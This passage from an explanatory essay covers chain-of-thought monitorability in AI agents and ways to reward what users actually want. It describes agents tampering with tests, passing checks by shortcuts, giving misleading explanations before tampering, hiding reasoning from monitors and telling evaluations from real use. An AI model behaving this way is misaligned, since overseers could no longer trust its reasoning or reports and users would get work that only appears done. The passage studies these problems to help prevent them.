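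Researchers measure the quality of that initial training by perplexity. A model that gives every correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a lower number means better prediction. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, the blogger draganover (2026) compiles further evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without written reasoning, and asks AI companies to publish how the two are related in their own models. If the link holds, developers cannot easily avoid the problem, because much of a model's improvement comes from lowering perplexity. However, both warning signs concern what a model could do. A model that could solve a problem without written reasoning may still write down its real reasons, and OpenAI calls the two measures imperfect. The UK government's AI Security Institute also reports in *How AI systems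 are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

The effect of reinforcement learning on how much an agent's reasoning reveals seems to depend on the reward. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* reports that training with automatic checks can make reasoning more revealing without aiming to. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that a wrong reward can make it less revealing. The eight attempts at a coding task suggest one way this could happen. If an attempt includes a respectable but irrelevant explanation and then passes by a shortcut, training strengthens both. Reasoning would then become least reliable where the check doesn't match the intended task, which is where a user most needs it.

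Developers can also train for readable reasoning. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's output. They measure this by mutual information,

I(c; y) = H(y) − H(y | c),

where H(y) is the uncertainty about the output before reading the reasoning and H(y | c) is what remains afterwards. Suppose an agent fixes the bug half the time and tampers with the test the other half. The initial uncertainty is 1 bit. If the reasoning always lets a reader predict which it will do with 90% confidence, 0.47 bits remain, so the text conveys 0.53 bits.

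The method needs no human labels. It also needs no monitor, which matters because a model trained against a monitor may learn to hide what the monitor looks for. The method made reasoning more revealing in three models whose reasoning had become less revealing, in one case through training against a monitor. In models that had not been degraded, it helped monitors predict unsafe answers. But text can predict an action without giving the reason for it. An agent that always wrote "the test is out of date" before tampering and "the code is wrong" before fixing the bug would earn the full reward, even if neither sentence gave its actual reason.

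### Putting the user's wishes into the reward

Since the gap starts with the check, developers can also try to reward more of what the user wants. For example, they can write principles, such as "do not change code unrelated to the request", and have a language model pick which of two answers follows them better. The model's choices then train a reward model, as people's choices do in learning from human feedback. Anthropic described an early version of this method, called Constitutional AI, in 2022.

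A rubric is more specific. It lists criteria for a task, each worth some points, and a language model scores the agent's work against them. METR's categories of rejection could become a rubric with 5 points for fixing the issue, 3 for breaking nothing else and 2 for following the project's standards. A correct but badly written patch would score 8, and a tidy patch that broke nothing but didn't fix the issue would score 5, though the maintainers would reject both. Adding up points lets a patch make up for failing one criterion by meeting others, just as a weighted sum let the hospital cart trade privacy for time. The designer could instead reward only patches that meet every criterion, but on a hard task the agent might then rarely succeed and have little to learn from.

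The marker can also be wrong about what happened. If it relies on the agent's own summary, it may give credit for work the agent never did, just as the evaluators approved of a robot hand that was only hovering in front of a ball.

METR's results suggest a limit to how well any rubric could match its users' judgments. The maintainers rejected nearly a third of the patches that their projects had actually merged, so a grader that perfectly reproduced one reviewer's decisions would still often disagree with another's. The maintainers agreed more about how close a patch was to being acceptable. On average, they rated the merged patches as 90% of the way there, which suggests that a graded score would be easier to reproduce than a decision to accept or reject.

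Principles and rubrics cannot cover wishes that nobody thought to write down, so an agent has to ask about them. A language model can ask in ordinary language, but training on automatic checks gives it little reason to. Suppose an issue does not specify whether a function should return an error or an empty list, and there is a 70% chance that the maintainer wants an error. If the tests accept both, the agent passes with either choice, and asking only takes extra time. If the reward is instead 1 when the maintainer approves and 0 otherwise, the best guess earns 0.7 on average. Asking earns 1 minus any penalty for the question, so it is better than guessing whenever that penalty is below 0.3. Training an agent this way requires either a person to answer its questions or a simulated user that answers as the real one would.

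The agents with impossible tasks had a related problem, because a score that counts only captured flags gives no credit for correctly reporting that a task cannot be done. Rewarding such reports would give agents an alternative to cheating, but it would also reward giving up unless evaluators could tell a correct report from giving up on a solvable task. ExploitGym's developers had not noticed that these tasks were impossible, and METR points out that this is not always easy to determine.

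### What carries over from small agents

Testing an agent in altered situations also works for language models, and Barzdukas and colleagues exposed their model's failure by changing only a label. But good behaviour in an altered test is weaker evidence for a language model than for a game-playing agent. The *Pong* agent could not know that a motionless opponent was a test, whereas Barzdukas and colleagues cite extensive evidence that leading language models can often tell an artificial evaluation from real use.

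Training on the situations where the agent does worst is harder to transfer to language-model agents, because the adversary that picks those situations needs the best possible return to calculate regret. If it treated an impossible task as solvable, it would calculate a regret of 1 for every honest attempt. It would then keep setting that task, and the agent could lower its apparent regret only by cheating.

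A language model already shares most of the user's vocabulary, which makes it easier to find out what the user expects. Nobody has to label thousands of screens to teach the model what a door is, and a user can correct it in a sentence. But the algorithms for recovering a user's expectations in small grid worlds go through every state the agent could reach. Nobody can list every text a language model could write, so the algorithms' guarantees do not apply here.

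Of these methods, pruning transfers least well to language models. The designers of the *Pong* agent repaired it by deleting the opponent from a list of objects. A language model has no such list of concepts to edit, and telling it to ignore the scorer does not remove its concept of a scorer. Withholding information about the scorer would not be enough either, because the agents in the July incident inferred a check that did not exist from what they read about the benchmark. Researchers can look for a direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to a concept, as they did with AlphaZero, and suppress it. But the direction may not match what the user means by the word, and the network may reconstruct the same information from the rest of its activity, much as the *Pong* agent could have recomputed a deleted distance from the coordinates.
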